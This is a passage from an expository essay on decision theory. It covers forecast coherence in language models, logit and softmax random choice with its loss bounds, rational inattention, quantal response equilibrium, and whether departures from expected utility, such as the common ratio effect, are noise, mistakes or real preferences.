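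That correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. A forecaster who is certain that nothing will ever change is perfectly coherent but inaccurate. There is some evidence that making a model more accurate makes it more consistent. Andrews, Chandak and co-authors trained a model on the outcomes of real events, and its forecasts became more consistent even though the training did not target consistency.

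Checking a few forecasts at a time can also understate how incoherent they are. Suppose a model gives 0.51 to rain with wind, 0.50 to rain without wind and 0.80 to rain. The first two answers are the smallest set that conflicts, because they add up to 1.01. Changing each by 0.005 would reconcile them, but they would then imply that rain is certain, which contradicts the third answer. To make all three coherent, at least one answer has to change by 0.07 or more. De Bona and Finger use an example of this kind to prove that any measure of incoherence that varies smoothly and equals zero only for coherent beliefs must take account of beliefs outside the smallest conflicting sets. Andrews's penalty does this by testing all the answers together.

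All these tests assume that a model acts on the probabilities it states. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and co-authors in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. A model could therefore give perfectly coherent forecasts and still not use them to maximise expected utility.

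## How well does an agent do if its choices are partly random?

An agent with coherent beliefs and sensible goals may still choose partly at random. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 participants did not make the same choice when the same options came up again. The theorem about lotteries does not cover such people. But if we know how an agent's choice probabilities depend on the utilities of its options, we can calculate how much utility it loses on average.

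### Models of random choice

The simplest model has a constant error rate. The agent usually picks the best option, but with some fixed probability it picks at random. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 5, and the agent picks at random 10% of the time. It loses 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 0.2 per choice on average. The model's weakness is that terrible mistakes are as common as trivial ones. If the third option were worth −1,000 instead of 5, the agent would pick it just as often and lose about 34 per choice on average.

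Under Luce's rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, each option has a positive value, and the agent picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total value. Logit choice, or softmax, is the version in which an option with utility u has the value exp(βu), so that

P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ).

The agent chooses by a softmax rule, which language models also use to pick their next word. When β is 0, the agent picks every option equally often, and as β grows, it picks the best option more often. With β = 1, it picks options worth 10, 9 and 5 about 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5% of the time. Large mistakes are rare here because each extra point of utility multiplies an option's odds by e^β, or about 2.7.

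The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 by assuming that people make no mistakes. In a random utility model, a person's utility for option i is uᵢ plus a term that the researcher can't observe, such as the convenience of a bus stop outside the person's door. The person picks the option with the highest total. Psychologists had treated choice itself as random, but McFadden attributed the randomness to the researcher's ignorance, according to the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work.

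The formula follows if the unobserved terms are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, meaning that its probability of being below x is exp(−e^(−βx)). For each option, let T = exp(−β × total utility), so that the option with the highest total utility has the lowest T. The probability that T exceeds t is then exp(−t·e^(βu)), which is also the probability of waiting longer than t for a phone call if calls come at random at an average rate of e^(βu). Picking the option with the highest total utility is therefore like answering whichever of several phones rings first, and each phone's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate of calls. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the unobserved terms should have this distribution.

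How much the agent loses depends on whether the random terms are mistakes or tastes, and we can't tell which from its choices in a single problem. If they are mistakes, the agent with β = 1 gets 9.71 on average, a loss of 0.29. If they are real tastes that average zero, it loses nothing and gets 10.32 on average. This is more than the 10 it would get from always taking the first option, because it takes a different option when that one happens to suit it better. From here on, we treat the random terms as mistakes.

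### A bound on the loss

The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how unpredictable a choice is. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0, when the agent always picks the same option, to log n, when it picks all n options equally often. Suppose that an agent sets its choice probabilities p to maximise

Σ pᵢuᵢ + H(p)/β.

Logit choice is the exact solution. Let qᵢ be the logit probabilities and let Z = Σ exp(βuⱼ), so that uᵢ = (log qᵢ + log Z)/β. If we substitute this for uᵢ, the objective becomes

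(log Z)/β − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. (This follows from log x ≤ x − 1.) The agent therefore does best by setting p equal to q.

Logit choice maximises average utility plus an entropy bonus, H(q)/β. Always picking the best option has zero entropy, so its total is just that option's utility. Logit choice has at least as high a total, so its average utility falls short of the best option's by at most H(q)/β. Since entropy over n options is at most log n, the expected loss is at most log(n)/β.

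For the options worth 10, 9 and 5 with β = 1, the actual loss is 0.29, the entropy is 0.61 and log 3 is 1.10. The bound of 1.10 would still hold if the worst option were worth −1,000. The loss would fall slightly, to 0.27, because the agent would almost never pick that option.

The earlier argument about two nearby functions gives the same bound. The agent's objective exceeds expected utility by between 0 and log(n)/β. Subtracting half of that maximum gap from the objective changes no choices and puts the two functions within δ = log(n)/(2β) of each other. The agent therefore loses at most 2δ = log(n)/β in expected utility.

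Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, credit the bound to McSherry and Talwar and ask whether another random rule could do better. An advantage of logit choice is its smoothness. If no utility changes by more than x, no choice probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2βx), so small errors in estimating utility don't cause sudden changes in behaviour. Epasto and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same guarantee on expected loss can be much smoother in this sense. When there are many options, the improvement is at most a factor of about eight.

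However, a logit agent approximately maximises utility only on average. It gives every option some chance, so it may pick the worst one on any given occasion. Epasto and colleagues show that any rule that is smooth in this sense has the same defect. They also construct a rule, smooth in a weaker sense, that never picks an option worth more than δ below the best. With δ = 2, it would never pick the option worth 5.

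### When there are many poor options

Suppose one option is worth 1, a million others are worth 0, and β = 10. The agent is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to pick the good option as any particular poor one. But with a million poor options, it picks the good one only about 2% of the time (22,026 out of 1,022,026) and loses 0.98 on average. The bound, 1.38, is useless here because the agent can't lose more than 1. With ten poor options instead of a million, the same agent would lose less than 0.0005 on average.

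So noise does more harm when there are many poor options, even if the agent can tell any two options apart just as well. A fairly small increase in precision can make up for this, because the precision needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Raising β from 10 to 13.8 lets the agent find the good option half the time, and raising it to 18.4 lets it do so 99% of the time.

Moderately bad options add the most to the expected loss, because the agent rarely picks very bad ones and loses little by picking nearly optimal ones. The expected loss is largest when all the inferior options are equally bad. With three options and β = 1, this maximum occurs when the inferior options are 1.46 below the best, and the loss is 0.46, less than half the bound. With a million and one options and β = 10, the largest possible loss is 1.05, about three quarters of the bound.

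### The red bus and the blue bus

Because the number of options matters so much, we need to know what counts as one option. Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that this property leads to absurd results when options are nearly identical.

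In a well-known example, a commuter takes a train or a red bus with equal probability. The bus company then adds a blue bus, and she doesn't care about colour. Luce's rule requires the odds between the train and the red bus to stay equal, and the two buses are equally attractive, so she now takes each of the three a third of the time. Adding a bus that differs only in colour has lowered her chance of taking the train from 1/2 to 1/3. It would be more natural for her to keep taking the train half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

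One repair is nested logit, which McFadden and others developed in the 1970s. It can treat the commuter as choosing first between bus and train, and then among the buses. Gul and colleagues propose a related model, in which the agent picks an attribute by a version of Luce's rule and then picks among the options that have it. In one of their examples, the attribute "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, so the agent takes the train 40% of the time, whether there is one bus or three. If Luce's rule were applied directly to the options, with each bus valued at 3 and the train at 2, three buses would reduce the train's share to 2/11, or 18%.

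The researcher still has to decide which options belong together. Gul and colleagues argue that the grouping depends on the agent, since someone who cares about colour would not treat the two buses as copies, and they show how to infer the relevant attributes from choices. The grouping can greatly affect the loss. If the million worthless options are all copies and the agent treats them as one, it finds the good option more than 99.99% of the time.

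### What the entropy term could stand for

So far, entropy has been a mathematical device, but several economists and computer scientists interpret it as a real cost, which would explain why an agent tolerates mistakes.

Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, interpret it as the effort of carrying out a decision. The agent knows which option it wants, but its hand trembles, and holding it steady takes work. For logit choice, the cost of this effort is (log n − H(p))/β. It is zero for an agent that picks completely at random and highest for one that never makes a mistake. With options worth 10, 9 and 5 and β = 1, logit choice gives up some utility to save more in effort:

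| Strategy | Average utility | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Logit choice | 9.71 | 0.49 | 9.22 |
| Always pick the best | 10.00 | 1.10 | 8.90 |

In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) also use the reduction in entropy to measure the effort of avoiding mistakes, and connect this measure to theories of how the brain represents value.

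*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost of reaching a smaller set depends only on its probability, less probable sets cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. The cost of reaching a set with probability p must then be proportional to −log p, so each halving of the probability adds the same amount. The agent starts with default probabilities p⁰, which might reflect habit, and incurs a cost for moving away from them. It picks option i with a probability proportional to p⁰ᵢ·exp(βuᵢ), which is ordinary logit choice if the default probabilities are equal.

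A good default can make up for a lot of noise. By the same argument as before, the loss is at most log(1/p⁰)/β, where p⁰ is the default probability of the best option, however many other options there are. If the agent with a million poor options has a default that gives the good one a 10% chance, then with β = 10 it picks the good one 99.96% of the time. A bad default makes the agent do worse, and if the default gives the best option zero probability, the agent will never pick it.

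Ortega and Braun also compare β to the number of options that an agent draws at random before taking the best one it has seen. They prove that the two kinds of agent behave alike when these numbers are large, but that is because both then pick the best option almost every time. At lower precision, the two kinds of agent can differ greatly. An agent that makes ten random draws from the million and one options would find the good one 0.001% of the time, while a logit agent with β = 10 would pick it 2% of the time. Matching the logit agent would take about 22,000 draws, so in this example β behaves more like the logarithm of the number of draws.

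An agent that deliberately weighed utility against the resources used in searching would face a harder problem than one that only maximised utility. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by supposing that the agent searches until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An observer then describes the result as a trade-off between utility and resources.

### Paying for information

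In Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention, the agent always picks the option that looks best to it, but it starts out unsure what its options are worth. Before choosing, it can ask any questions it likes. Asking lowers its utility by λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, which is roughly a fixed amount for each yes-or-no question. Its choices seem random to an observer because it stops asking before it is certain.

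Suppose λ = 0.5 and a firm can interview two applicants, one worth 1 to it and the other worth 0, but doesn't know beforehand which is which. Hiring at random is worth 0.50 on average. Finding out for certain costs 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35, which leaves 0.65. The firm does best by interviewing just enough to hire the better applicant 88% of the time, which costs 0.16 and leaves 0.72. The 88% is the logit probability with β = 1/λ = 2.

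Matějka and McKay prove that the formula is exactly logit choice whenever the agent can't tell the options apart in advance. Otherwise, the formula has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, with default probabilities that depend on the agent's prior beliefs and on λ. When information costs more, the agent relies more on its prior beliefs. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as cutting the cost of information to a tenth, so the agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

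This model also handles the buses. If the commuter knows in advance that the two buses are equally fast, she ignores the difference between them, and adding the second doesn't change how often she takes the train. Matějka and McKay also consider buses of uncertain speed. Each is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the train is worth 1/2 for certain. If the buses are always equally fast, she takes one of them half the time. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, she never takes the train, because one bus must be better than the train and she only needs to find out which.

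Adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which can't happen in any random utility model. For example, an investor who is fairly sure that a new drug will fail might put her money in a savings account without reading the trial results. If a broker then offers her a large bet that the drug will fail, the results become worth reading. If they are good, she buys shares in the drug company, which she could have bought before but wouldn't have.

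These results all depend on measuring information by entropy, which *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) describes as "a highly specific functional form". A growing literature studies other information costs, but extending the results to them has proved difficult.

### Is a noisy agent ideal after all?

If one of these costs is real, a logit agent is an ideal maximiser of utility minus the cost of effort or information, and what it saves in effort or information outweighs the "loss" of 0.29. But its choice probabilities still differ from those of an expected utility maximiser who ignores such costs. Given two equally good options, an ideal expected utility maximiser is indifferent between taking either one and tossing a coin, whereas an agent with the entropy term strictly prefers the coin toss.

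The claim can also become impossible to refute if we choose the cost after seeing the agent's choices. Any behaviour, even reliably picking the worst option, would then count as optimal, because we could always assume that choosing differently would have had too high a cost.

Fixing the form of the cost in advance restores some testable predictions. If a logit agent picks an option worth 10 over one worth 9 in 73% of trials, then β = 1, and it must pick an option worth 9 over one worth 5 in 98% of trials. The odds of its picking one option over another must also stay the same when a third is added. Many of the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested violated this second requirement in their attitudes to portfolios. This counts against plain logit choice, but not necessarily against rational inattention, because a new option can change what is worth finding out.

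### Noisy players in games

The problem of refutation has caused the most debate in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given what the others do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaces these perfect responses with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses randomly, favouring actions with higher expected payoffs, and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. With logit choice, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as β grows.

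Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. If they match, Ann wins $4 for two heads or $1 for two tails, and if they don't, Ben wins $1. In the Nash equilibrium, Ben shows heads 20% of the time, which gives Ann an average of 80 cents whatever she does. Ann shows heads half the time, whatever the size of her prize for two heads, because if she favoured one side, Ben could exploit it.

In the logit equilibrium with β = 1 per dollar, Ann shows heads 72% of the time and Ben 39%. Ann earns about 27 cents less on average than she would by always showing heads, which is her best response to Ben. But she still averages $1.30, compared with 80 cents in the Nash equilibrium, and Ben's average rises from 50 to 55 cents. The loss bound limits how much a player loses relative to her best response to what the others actually do, so it doesn't imply that everyone would be better off if all the noise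 disappeared.

Quantal response equilibrium has fitted behaviour well in experiments on auctions, bargaining and coordination where Nash equilibrium did not. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) shows that a good fit may mean very little. If the noise can have any distribution, the model can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the noise must average zero and be independent across actions.

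Their proof also works for a single agent. For example, an agent might choose between options worth 10 and 5 and pick the worse one 90% of the time. Noise that averages zero can explain this if the agent sees the better option's value exactly, but sees the worse option's value with an error of +6 with probability 0.9 and −54 with probability 0.1. The worse option then seems to be worth 11 in 90% of choices, so the agent picks it. By this standard, an agent can be wrong 90% of the time and still count as a noisy utility maximiser.

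Requiring the noise to be independent and identically distributed, as logit choice does, rules this out, because the agent must then pick better options more often than worse ones. How much else it rules out depends on the game. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, a player in any logit equilibrium with β above a certain threshold almost never chooses one of their three actions. Across these equilibria, however, the player can divide their choices between the other two in nearly any proportion, provided that they choose the better one at least as often.

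Haile and colleagues conclude that testing the model requires further assumptions, not that the model is wrong. They recommend comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the noise stays the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded to an early draft with a stricter version of the model, in which players must choose better actions more often than worse ones and choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues later tried to avoid choosing a particular formula for the noise by predicting a set of possible behaviours.

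Haile and colleagues review comparisons across games, which give mixed results. One study of the traveller's dilemma explained behaviour at different payoffs with a single noise distribution. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested that assumption on auctions and rejected it, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a single distribution predicted behaviour poorly across a range of games. Most studies estimate a new β for each treatment, and some find that it changes as players gain experience. A β measured in one setting therefore does not reliably predict how much the same person would lose in another.

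## Are people's departures from expected utility noise or something systematic?

People choose partly at random, and random choice alone can produce the common ratio effect, which we have so far treated as a fixed feature of someone's preferences.

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility apart from logit noise with β = 20, and assigns a utility of 1 to 4,000 and 0.85 to 3,000. In the first of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, A (an 80% chance of 4,000) has an expected utility of 0.80 and B (3,000 for certain) has 0.85, so the agent picks B about 73% of the time. The second problem divides every chance of winning by four, which also divides the gap in expected utility by four. C (a 20% chance of 4,000) now has an expected utility of 0.20 and D (a 25% chance of 3,000) has 0.2125, so the agent picks D only about 56% of the time.

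If its errors in the two problems are independent, the agent picks B and then C, the common ratio pattern, about 32% of the time (0.73 × 0.44). It picks A and then D, the reverse pattern, only about 15% of the time. An experimenter who expected random errors to be equally common in both directions would conclude that the agent especially likes certainty. Echenique and Tserenjigmid report that Loomes warned in 2005 that when people choose the safer option less often, this is evidence against expected utility only under some models of noise.

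### What noise can't do

"Prospect Theory" (1979) reports that 80% of people chose a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds (B) over an 80% chance of 4,000 (A), but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 (C) over a 25% chance of 3,000 (D). A noisy expected utility maximiser that prefers B to A would never pick C more than half the time, however noisy it is, because dividing both probabilities by four shrinks the safer option's advantage but doesn't reverse it. A logit agent that takes B 80% of the time would take C only 41% of the time, so if the participants were all alike, noise could explain only part of the result.

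But people differ, and a mixed group can produce majorities for both B and C, even though no single noisy agent would favour both. Suppose everyone is a logit expected utility maximiser with β = 40, and that 55% of them value 3,000 at 0.9 while the rest value it at 0.6. The first group nearly always takes B, but takes C only 27% of the time. The second group nearly always takes A, and takes C 88% of the time. Overall, 54% take B and 54% take C, although each person would choose consistently without the noise.

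McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that we can therefore infer little from the existing experiments without strong assumptions about noise. In an appendix, they calculate the largest share of people who could take C in such mixtures if everyone still picks the option they prefer at least half the time. If noise affects everybody more in the second problem, and 80% take B, at most 60% can take C. The 65% in the 1979 experiment exceeds this limit, but with only 95 participants the difference could be due to chance. If some people make more errors in the first problem and others in the second, the limit rises to 70%.

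Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a theory allowed this much freedom is almost impossible to refute. They simulated noisy choices by an agent that follows prospect theory, with 100 choices in each problem. The test that allows for every such mixture rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations. Their own test, which looks for a majority choosing the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other, rejected it in 9,727. They applied this same test to the 143 published designs discussed earlier. A rejection rules out a single noisy expected-utility maximiser as the explanation, but not the mixed group described above.

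They also question whether noise should produce the effect at all. Suppose the agent's tastes fluctuate, so that 3,000 is worth 0.85 to it at one moment and 0.75 at another, but it maximises expected utility exactly at each moment. It then takes both B and D whenever 3,000 is worth more than 0.8, so it should take them equally often. Any difference counts against expected utility.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this model because adding separate noise to each lottery produces violations of independence and sometimes leads the agent to choose a dominated option. That is a good reason not to call the noisy agent an expected utility maximiser, but a weaker reason to doubt that people behave like that agent, since many people in the budget experiments did choose dominated options.

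### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations. With the numbers from the 1979 experiment, they would ask what sum for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum, won with a 25% chance, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions, because in each case the sum's utility must be 0.8 times that of 4,000. The prospect theory agent described earlier would answer about 2,070 to the first and about 3,040 to the second. Random errors make individual answers too high or too low, but if the errors average zero, the average gap between the two answers is still correct.

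In the 2024 study, McGranaghan and colleagues put questions of this kind to 900 people online. They replaced the 80% with chances from 10% to 90%, and multiplied the probabilities by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in the second question. They found no systematic preference for the common ratio pattern. They also had the same participants make ordinary choices, and used these to show how noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the preference.

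Noise can also produce an apparent liking for certainty when people state how much a gamble is worth. Suppose that an expected utility maximiser's utility for money is its square root. It is asked what sum for certain is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum is as good at a 25% chance as 4,000 is at a 20% chance. Without noise, it would answer 2,560 both times. Now suppose it misjudges each comparison by 2 units of utility, up or down with equal probability. In the first question, this shifts the utility of the sum it names by 2 units. In the second, the shift is 8 units, because the agent has only a 25% chance of getting the sum. Since the sum is the square of its utility, these errors raise the average answer by the square of their size, to 2,564 in the first question and 2,624 in the second. The agent seems to like certainty because, on average, it names a smaller sum when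 that sum is certain.

This bias makes the common ratio preference easier to find, so it can't explain why the 2024 study didn't find it. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the size of the errors can differ freely between the two questions, the averages could be almost anything, depending on how risk-averse the agent is. Researchers can instead count how many people give a higher answer to the second question than to the first. That works if the errors are suitably symmetric, which is hard to check.

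The choice of problems also affects how often the common ratio effect appears. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect theory agent on 3,645 pairs of problems with varied prizes and probabilities. The agent showed the effect in only 10.5% of them, because in the rest one option was too attractive for the preference to reverse. When they applied their majority test to the choices from the 2024 study, they found the effect in 10% of the problems, about what such an agent would produce. But they also found the reverse effect in 10%, which the simulated agent never showed.

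A larger study by the same team partly reconciles these findings. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected valuations from 2,102 people, using 20 combinations of probabilities. This time they found a common ratio preference when the second problem multiplied the probabilities by a small factor. The preference weakened as the factor rose, and disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8. About a third of the 143 earlier designs used exactly the 1979 probabilities, where the factor is 0.25. The effect therefore seems to be real, but limited to a smaller range of problems than the published experiments suggest.

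The new data also contain a departure that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not predict. Suppose someone can have $27 for certain, a 90% chance of $35, or a mixture that gives her a 10% chance of playing that gamble and $27 otherwise. If she prefers the sure $27 to the gamble, expected utility implies that she also prefers it to the mixture. But on average, people needed a smaller top prize to give up the sure $27 for the mixture than to give it up for the gamble. The difference was largest when the gamble was unlikely to pay and the mixture gave only a small chance of playing it. People's valuations varied a great deal, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation comes from real differences in preference.

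All of this assumes that valuations aren't biased in ways that differ between the questions. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) show that the usual assumption of unbiased noise is false. They had 252 people value pairs of lotteries in four formats. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When asked what prize, won with a 20% chance, would be as good as each lottery, people valued the 2% chance more highly on average. When asked what chance of $30 would be as good, they valued the 20% chance more highly. A person with stable preferences and unbiased errors should rank the lotteries the same way in every format, but each format produced a different pattern of rankings across all the pairs.

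Shubatt and Yang argue that people's answers drift towards the range of prices that are hard to compare with the lottery. If two questions are equally hard, the drift is the same in both, and the difference between the answers is still informative. They show that McGranaghan and colleagues' paired questions meet this condition. A single valuation, such as the price someone puts on a gamble, does not, so it is a poor measure of their risk aversion.

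### Errors that don't average out

An error can also be systematic without reflecting a preference. According to Shubatt and Yang, Enke and Graeber (2023) found that people with more cognitive uncertainty, meaning doubt about what an option is worth to them, give answers closer to the middle of the range.

Suppose, for example, that an agent moves every uncertain probability a fifth of the way towards 50%, but recognises when an outcome is certain. It treats 80% as 74%, 25% as 30% and 20% as 26%. If it values 3,000 at 0.85, as before, then B is worth 0.85 and A seems worth 0.74, so it takes B. In the second problem, C seems worth 0.26 and D seems worth 0.255, so it takes C. The agent shows the common ratio pattern every time, although it has no special liking for certainty and its choices are not random. It also treats a 10% chance as 18%, so it overpays for long shots.

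Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for mistakes of this sort by removing the risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. They saw both as a set of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random, while a mirror pays a hundredth of the total. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is worth exactly $2.50, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

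People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and often by as much. They behaved as if they were weighting probabilities unevenly and were averse to losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and no possible losses. Those who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing a complicated object rather than from preferences about risk.

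Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu challenged this in a 2025 comment, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants chose dominated options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly. The objection is serious because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike, so we can't infer from the matching values why she values lotteries as she does.

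In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a response to a critical post on a research blog, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory, saying that the theory describes how people behave and the experiment offers evidence about what that description captures. A longer reply argues that some of the criticisms target claims the paper did not make, and defends the more modest claim that complexity influences how people value lotteries. The comment makes it hard to use the mirrors to estimate the size of that influence, but doesn't refute the claim that it exists.

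There is also no agreed way to identify which choices are mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in experiments on risky choice: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly wrong. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for people's true attitudes to risk.

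### The same choices, different preferences

Someone who takes B and C may maximise expected utility but have made a random error, may consistently misjudge probabilities, or may really value certainty. Repeating the problems helps to test the first explanation, but the other two can predict the same choices every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour fits many pairs of reward function and planner. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a function behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that function, so the same behaviour could be the best or the worst possible by the agent's own reward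 function.

Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't reliably identify the sensible one. Saying that someone minimises the negative of a utility function predicts the same behaviour as saying that they maximise the function, and the description is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such absurd explanations are always among the simplest or close to it. To infer what people want, we therefore need assumptions about how they make mistakes, and we can't get those assumptions from their behaviour alone.

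Response times can help separate preferences from noise if we assume that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In 2021, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer developed a method based on this assumption, for data in which a person makes the same choice many times. If, for every time limit t, she has picked x within t seconds at least as often as she has picked y, then x is at least as good as y for her. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues apply the method to the common ratio effect.

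To see why, let G be how much better x seems than y on a given occasion, including noise. The noise averages zero, so the average of G is the true difference in utility. She picks x when G is positive and y when it is negative, and she decides faster the further G is from zero. The choices she makes within t seconds are therefore those where G is above some threshold v or below −v. If x is ahead at every time limit, then P(G > v) ≥ P(G < −v) for every v. The average of G is

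∫₀^∞ [P(G > v) − P(G < −v)] dv,

so it can't be negative, whatever the distribution of the noise.

The method also handles the agent from the last section that picks an option worth 5 over one worth 10 in 90% of choices. The worse option seems better by only 1 in those choices, while the better option seems better by 59 in the other 10%. Larger perceived differences produce faster choices, so the right choices are the fastest. The condition therefore fails for the worse option, and the method supports no conclusion from the 90% majority.

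Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make 198 choices each, 11 for each of 18 pairs of lotteries. Every student was inconsistent at least once in the pairs that tested for the common ratio effect and the effect from Allais's hundred-ticket problem, but the study's method still identified a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students with identifiable preferences preferred the gamble to a sure sum. When the probabilities were scaled down, between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option. The effect from Allais's problem also appeared in two of the three versions tested.

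Because the method examines each person separately, a mixture of different people can't explain these results, and neither can noise that averages zero. But the paper's title goes further than the evidence, since the agent that treats 20% as 26% would also pass the test every time, as its error never averages out. The method also assumes that people choose equally fast for a given difference in apparent utility, whichever option seems better. That may not hold when one option is a sure sum, which is quicker to read than a lottery. So the experiment is strong evidence that the common ratio effect is systematic, but it doesn't settle whether it is a preference or a mistake.

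### What this means for expected utility as an approximation

If people's departures from expected utility were only random, expected utility would describe exactly what they want, and the remaining question would be how often they fail to choose what they want. Chambers and Echenique cite work by Loomes and by McGranaghan and colleagues as evidence that a small perturbation of expected utility can explain common violations. But the perturbation in that work is random, and Chambers and Echenique's own theorem requires fixed preferences, so the theorem applies directly only to the systematic part of people's behaviour.

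If the systematic part of people's departures from expected utility reflects real preferences, no expected utility function represents those preferences exactly. One may still come close enough for many purposes, as one did for the prospect theory agent.

If people are making systematic mistakes instead, expected utility may describe what they want well but predict their choices badly. The agent that misjudges probabilities always takes C, although D is better by its own utilities. An adviser who switched it to D would make it better off by 0.0125, equivalent to a 1.25 percentage point higher chance of winning 4,000. If the agent took C because it really preferred it, the same advice would make it worse off.

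## How much does a small error cost?

The agent that misjudges probabilities picks the worse lottery every time, but loses only 0.0125 per choice because the other lottery is only slightly better. When an agent chooses an amount, such as how much of a budget to spend on apples, there is a general reason to expect small errors to reduce utility only slightly.

### Why errors near the best choice are cheap

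Let U(x) be the utility of choosing the amount x, and let x* be the best amount. If U is smooth and x* is not at the end of the available range, the slope of U at x* must be zero. Otherwise the agent could do better by choosing slightly more or slightly less. For a small error d, the loss is therefore

U(x*) − U(x* + d) ≈ ½ |U″(x*)| d².

The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

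Suppose a shopper's utility is ½ log a + ½ log b, where a and b are the kilos of apples and pears she buys. If she spends a share s of her income m on apples, her utility is log m + ½ log(s(1 − s)), plus a term that depends only on prices. The best share is one half, whatever the prices. If she spends any other share, she is only as well off as an ideal shopper with 2√(s(1 − s)) times her income.

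| Share spent on apples | Loss, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.02% |
| 55% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 40% |

For a small error d, the loss is about 2d², or 2% for an error of ten percentage points. At 90%, where the error is 40 points, this gives 32% but the true loss is 40%, so the formula is only reliable near the optimum.

### Small errors in a large market

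An error can do little harm to the person who makes it and still matter to everyone else. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this point in 1985 in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* A person's own loss grows with the square of her error, but the effect on the market typically grows in proportion to the error.

To see this in the fruit example, suppose half the people in a village each grow a kilo of apples, the other half each grow a kilo of pears, and all have the utility function above. If everyone spends half their income on each fruit, the two prices are equal and everyone eats half a kilo of each. If everyone spends 55% on apples instead, apples become 22% more expensive than pears (0.55/0.45). The apple growers now eat 0.55 kilos of each fruit and the pear growers 0.45. The pear growers are 10% worse off, but a pear grower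 who corrected her own spending would gain only about 0.5%.

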